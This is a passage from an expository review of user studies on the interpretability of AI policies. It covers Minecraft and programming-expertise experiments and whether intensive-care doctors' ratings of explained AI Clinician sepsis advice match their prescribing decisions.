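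| Group | Correct | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 20 |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 |
| Drew paths with feedback | 67% | 40 |

Practice nearly doubled the time people spent but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Without feedback, 34% of the paths they drew broke the rules. A single session may be too short, since the studies of Z found that years of experience were what mattered.

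Familiarity with formal methods had no significant effect in this study, which seems to contradict the earlier result. The length of the tests may explain the difference. If everyone had the same 65% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The observed standard deviation was also 15 points, so the scores contain little information about who was better at the task. In the earlier study, which had 30 questions, luck would have produced a standard deviation of about 9 points, but the observed one was 20, so those scores did reflect differences between people. The result from the ten-question test is therefore weak evidence that familiarity makes no difference.

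### Minecraft players who were slower with explanations

Paleja and colleagues studied domain expertise in Minecraft. Thirty people, all with at least 20 hours of experience in the game, built a house with an AI partner that collected and crafted materials. The partner followed decision trees with two levels of questions. Each person built the house three times, once with no explanation on the screen, once with a short phrase about what the partner was doing, and once with the partner's decision tree and the current path highlighted.

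The times from the solo test fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without, and also when the screen showed more of the partner's policy. This fits the researchers' suggestion that reading the policy distracted experts from building.

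The ratings, however, were similar in both groups, and Paleja and colleagues combined them. Overall, people felt closer to the partner with the tree and rated it as more intelligent and a better teammate than the partner with no explanation. The experts may therefore have preferred a partner whose explanations slowed them down.

That would not necessarily be a mistake, because the questions were about the partner, and a player may reasonably value a partner that shows its reasoning even if the player loses some time. Slower building also does not mean that the experts misunderstood the tree. In a separate study by the same team, 48 people who watched the game answered questions about the partner's future behaviour better when they could see the tree. The rating study had only 17 experts and 13 novices, so the ratings could also have differed somewhat without the study detecting it.

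### Programming skill in the Karel and MicroRTS studies

Bashir and colleagues asked people to rate their own programming skill from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert). The average was 2.68 in the Karel study and 1.78 in the MicroRTS study. Interpretability ratings, averaged over all the programs in each study, were 3.4 out of 5 for Karel and 3.6 for MicroRTS, so more skilled programmers might appear to give lower ratings.

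The comparison cannot support that conclusion. The two groups came from computing departments in different countries and read different programs in different languages. The MicroRTS group also saw a worked example first, because its language was less like languages people usually know. Any of these differences could have changed the ratings. The average for Karel also depends heavily on which programs the researchers included, since people rated some far higher than others.

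A comparison within each study would be much better. Skill varied considerably in both groups, with standard deviations of 0.82 and 0.86, and everyone in a group judged the same programs. The researchers could therefore have tested whether skilled programmers rated long programs relatively higher, or whether their ratings better predicted whether they picked the right video. The paper and its appendices contain no breakdown by skill.

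Bashir and colleagues expect people with general programming experience to find the combined measurements in oblique trees uninterpretable, but they think experts might be able to follow small oblique trees. Their study included no oblique trees, so this prediction is untested.

### Familiarity, judgement and overconfidence

Experts might rate a policy differently from non-experts for at least three reasons. They may be used to its form, they may know enough about the field to judge the policy's decisions, or they may overestimate how well they have understood it.

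Familiarity is the best-supported reason for differences in ranking. It explains why people with computer science experience favoured programs in the self-driving study, and it fits the physicians' comments about flow charts. It also helps explain why one group's ranking may not apply to others. If doctors like trees because their guidelines look like trees, a hospital can use a survey of doctors to decide what to print, but the survey is a poor guide to what an engineer should use to find faults in the same policy.

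Overconfidence in a familiar notation would produce the same ratings as a real benefit from familiarity, so a study needs a task to distinguish them. If programmers rate a program highly and also predict its actions more accurately, familiarity has helped them, but if only their ratings rise, they are overconfident. The self-driving study comes closest to this test, but its score mixes accuracy with confidence. The temporal logic study provides the most direct evidence of overconfidence, though it had 13 participants and measured confidence in individual answers rather than ratings of a form.

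The main reason to ask doctors rather than members of the public is that doctors can judge a policy's content, but none of these experiments tested this. Nearly everyone knows how a car should behave on a highway, and none of the participants had played the capture-the-flag game before. The researchers did not ask the Minecraft experts whether the partner's decisions were good. The best evidence is still the comments from the INTERPOLE clinicians, some of whom criticised the medical content when asked only about the picture.

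A single experiment could separate these three explanations. Doctors and programmers would see sensible and faulty treatment policies, each written both as a tree and as a program. A faulty policy might order another scan for a patient who already has severe dementia. Everyone would rate each policy and predict its decisions. If familiarity matters most, doctors will favour the trees and programmers the programs, whether or not the policy is faulty, and both groups will predict better with the form they prefer. If doctors judge the content, they will rate the faulty policy lower in either form, while programmers will not notice the fault. If experts are overconfident, they will rate the familiar form higher but predict its decisions no better.

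## Do doctors' opinions of an explained policy match their decisions?

Doctors' general ratings of an explained policy often predict poorly whether it changes what they prescribe. The evidence comes from studies of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis is a recurring test case for reinforcement learning in medicine, according to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), because treatment is a series of decisions, the outcomes matter and there are many records to use. Unlike the doctors in the dementia surveys, those in the sepsis studies had to choose a treatment with a policy's advice in front of them.

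### A table with 750 rows

Sepsis can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs such as noradrenaline that raise blood pressure) or both. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Existing guidelines cannot determine the best combination for every patient.

The best-known learned policy for this decision is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They divided the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients, called states. Each of the 25 possible actions combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. They then estimated how good the long-term outcome would be after each action in each state. The policy is a table with 750 rows that gives the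 action with the highest estimate for each state.

Looking up a row is easy, but a doctor could not simulate the policy by hand in any reasonable time, because finding the right row would take over 30,000 subtractions. The right row is the one for the group whose average values are closest to the new patient's on more than 40 measurements.

Doctors also have good reasons to question the policy's advice. They treat the sickest patients differently for reasons that the records only partly capture, so a drug reserved for those patients can look more harmful than it is. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* that critics found early sepsis models recommending nonsensical actions and undertreating the most severe cases.

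### How far advice moved the doses

Nagendran, Festor, Komorowski and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested the AI Clinician on 86 intensive-care doctors. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 12 patients. For some patients, they saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw the doses that doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's suggested doses, or those suggested doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could compare prescriptions made with the extra information to those made with the data alone.

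| Additional information | Change in fluid (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.87) | 0.04 (p = 0.20) |
| AI suggestion | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.01) |
| AI suggestion with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The AI's suggestions changed the prescriptions, but adding an explanation made no clear difference. The uncertainty is large, though, as the standard deviations suggest the explanation could have raised or lowered the change in fluid by 40 ml per hour or more. The measure also treats increases and decreases the same, so chance differences between groups of doctors inflate every figure in the table.

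The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of their group. This showed doctors why the patient belonged in a particular row of the table, but not why that row contained its dose. Several doctors said the measurements did not seem like physiologically plausible reasons.

At the end, doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Trainees' ratings averaged 2.22 and senior doctors' averaged 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely doctors followed the explained suggestions, and Nagendran and colleagues conclude that this casts doubt on self-reports as a way to evaluate explanations.

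The result is weaker evidence against self-reports than it seems. Each doctor saw only about three explained suggestions, too few to reliably measure how often that doctor follows them. Adherence is also the wrong measure of whether an explanation is useful. A doctor who learns from an explanation that a suggestion rests on an irrelevant measurement should rate the explanation as very useful and ignore the suggestion. Another doctor may find an explanation equally useful because it confirms that the suggested dose is sensible, and then follow the suggestion. With enough doctors of both kinds, usefulness ratings would be unrelated to adherence even if every rating were accurate.

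Experience made little difference either. More experienced doctors chose vasopressor doses slightly closer to the AI's, but the correlation between years of experience and distance from the AI's dose was only −0.086. The paper reports this as non-significant, although the p-value is 0.047. Because there were several such tests and no correction for their number, the result is weak evidence that experience matters.

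### Where doctors looked

Doctors spent about as long on a case with an explanation (83 seconds) as on one without (79 seconds), so they may have barely read the explanation. To find out what doctors look at, the same group ran an experiment in a simulated hospital ward and reported it in two papers. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) covers the eye-tracking, and *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) covers the decisions.

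Thirty-eight doctors each assessed six patients, played by a mannequin, with a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher acting as the nurse. The doctors prescribed both drugs, saw an AI suggestion with four explanations on a large screen, and could then revise their doses. The researchers had invented the six suggestions, four safe and two unsafe, with doses that were far too high or too low. One unsafe suggestion was a large increase in vasopressors for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

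Eye-tracking glasses recorded usable data from 19 of the doctors. These doctors made an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a significant difference. But they did not pay significantly more attention to the four explanations when the advice was unsafe. They also did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more often, which they might have done if they were trying to work out what was wrong.

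Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention "almost entirely" to the suggestion itself, but their averages suggest that the explanations may account for more of it. They report a mean of 94 fixations on the explanations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. If these are averages per explanation, the four explanations account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or about 30%. They acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect such a difference reliably. They also used the same explanations for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so doctors had little to gain from studying them more closely when the advice was unsafe.

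After the experiment, doctors rated the explanations' usefulness from 0 to 4. Their overall rating was 3.2, much more favourable than in the earlier study. The ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four types of explanation. Doctors gave the lowest rating, 1.4, to a description of the three past cases that had most influenced the AI's training. Yet this explanation drew the most attention for its size, 6.1 times what chance would predict, while the list of important measurements drew the least, at 3.3 times.

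Reading time probably explains much of this difference, since the past cases were mostly text and the list of measurements was mostly a graphic that doctors could take in at a glance. Doctors may look at an explanation for a long time because it is helpful, or because it is wordy or confusing. Eye-tracking can show that a doctor never looked at an explanation, which would make a high usefulness rating suspicious, but it can't show what doctors understood from the explanations they did look at.

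### Influence and safety

Both papers also calculate how far each doctor moved toward the advice:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (suggested dose − initial dose)

If a doctor plans to give 100 ml of fluid per hour, sees a suggestion of 300 ml and settles on 150 ml, the influence score is 50/200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. The score is undefined if the doctor had already chosen the suggested dose, because the formula would divide by zero.

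Influence scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but doctors' judgements of the advice differed greatly. Doctors said they would stop the suggested treatment in 83% of unsafe cases and 29% of safe ones if a machine were about to give it automatically. Including doctors who asked for a senior opinion raises the figure for unsafe cases to 92%.

The size of the change in dose is just as misleading. Doctors changed vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kg per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. A researcher who took larger changes as a sign of success would therefore rate the unsafe advice higher. It changed doses more at least partly because it was so far from what the doctors had planned, which left more room for change.

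Other people can also sway doctors' decisions. In one unsafe case per doctor, the "nurse" argued against the doctor's decision about stopping the treatment. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and let the unsafe treatment go ahead, without any new information about how the AI worked.

### Following part of the advice

In the United States, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from real records. The researchers used their own copy of the AI Clinician, retrained on newer data. The clinicians treated one patient without AI, one with a suggestion in text, one with a chart of the measurements that placed the patient in a state, and one with a chart comparing five treatments.

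On a seven-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than with text alone. They also rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive. But their confidence in the treatments they chose did not differ significantly between the four displays. They agreed fully with the AI in about 42% of decisions whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they saw no suggestion.

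The explanations therefore improved clinicians' opinions of the AI but had no visible effect on their decisions. However, each percentage comes from only 24 decisions, so an observed rate of 42% is compatible with a true rate of about 24% to 61%. The text also always appeared before the charts, so clinicians may have rated the charts higher partly because they were getting used to the system.

The recordings show why agreement stayed flat. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, three accepted or rejected each suggestion as a whole, and two always accepted at least part of it. The largest group, twelve clinicians, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. They might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or delay one of the treatments. Most of these decisions count as rejections when only full agreement is measured.

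The negotiators rated the AI's usefulness at 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.8 for everyone else. Opinions did match behaviour once the researchers measured behaviour in enough detail. However, the match is not fully independent evidence, because the researchers grouped clinicians by what they said while deciding, and a clinician who spoke warmly about a suggestion would probably also have rated it highly.

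### Equal ratings, different decisions

None of these studies could show whether a doctor's final treatment was the best one. For *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (October 2026) asked five sepsis experts to score every available treatment for six complex cases, and counted a decision as optimal if it had the highest score for that case. The experts had to discuss 28 of the 88 scores because they initially disagreed, so the standard is informed opinion rather than known outcomes.

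The preregistered experiment included 228 critical-care physicians. The AI found 100 similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. It was not trained by reinforcement learning, but it still gives an action for every state. Each physician saw the AI's advice in one of three formats and also treated one patient without it.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if physicians had always followed the advice |
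|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| None | 47.1% | – |

Physicians made significantly better decisions when shown a recommended treatment than when shown options to avoid. They also did better with a recommended treatment than with no advice, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Yet at the end of the study, the three groups gave their format similar usability ratings (p = 0.275). Each physician had seen only one format, so they had nothing to compare it with.

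Physicians' answers to more specific questions did differ between formats. After each case, physicians chose from eight ways the AI might have influenced their thinking. Those who saw a recommended treatment were more likely to say that the AI had given them an initial plan or made them second-guess their own. In written comments, 23 physicians in the "avoid" group, which made the worst decisions, said they would rather know what to do than what not to do. Physicians' opinions thus contained useful information that the overall usability score did not capture.

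The results also show why agreement with an AI is a bad measure of success. A physician who followed every recommendation would have had a perfect agreement score but made an optimal decision less than a third of the time. Physicians who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for physicians without advice, and this increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. Choosing something close to a poor recommendation, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan, seems to have helped. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, so a new study would need to confirm it.

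### What a changed prescription can show

These experiments varied the advice that doctors saw, so they provide good evidence that advice can change treatment, but much weaker evidence about whether doctors understood it. One clinician in the think-aloud study accepted a suggested vasopressor that they would not have chosen alone, because "it's a coin toss anyway". Another rejected a suggestion of 75 ml of fluid over four hours, explaining that the patient was probably losing a lot of fluid because of high blood sugar. The second clinician engaged much more closely with the treatment, even though the suggestion did not influence them.

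Neither response measures whether the doctor understood the policy. None of these experiments included a prediction task, which could test understanding by asking, for example, which dose the AI would suggest if the same patient's blood pressure were lower. A doctor's treatment choice cannot replace such a task, because a doctor may predict the AI's dose perfectly and still consider it wrong.

The studies also tested explanations of a policy rather than the form of the policy. One clinician looked at the chart of measurements and asked why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, would lead to fluids instead of vasopressors. The chart did not show why, because it covered only how the patient had been assigned to a state. The chart comparing five treatments was closer to the policy's form, since it displayed part of one row of the table of estimated values. But no group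 saw the whole policy, or a version of it rewritten as a decision tree. The low usefulness ratings in the 2023 experiment are therefore opinions of five listed measurements, and doctors might rate a readable version of the policy quite differently.
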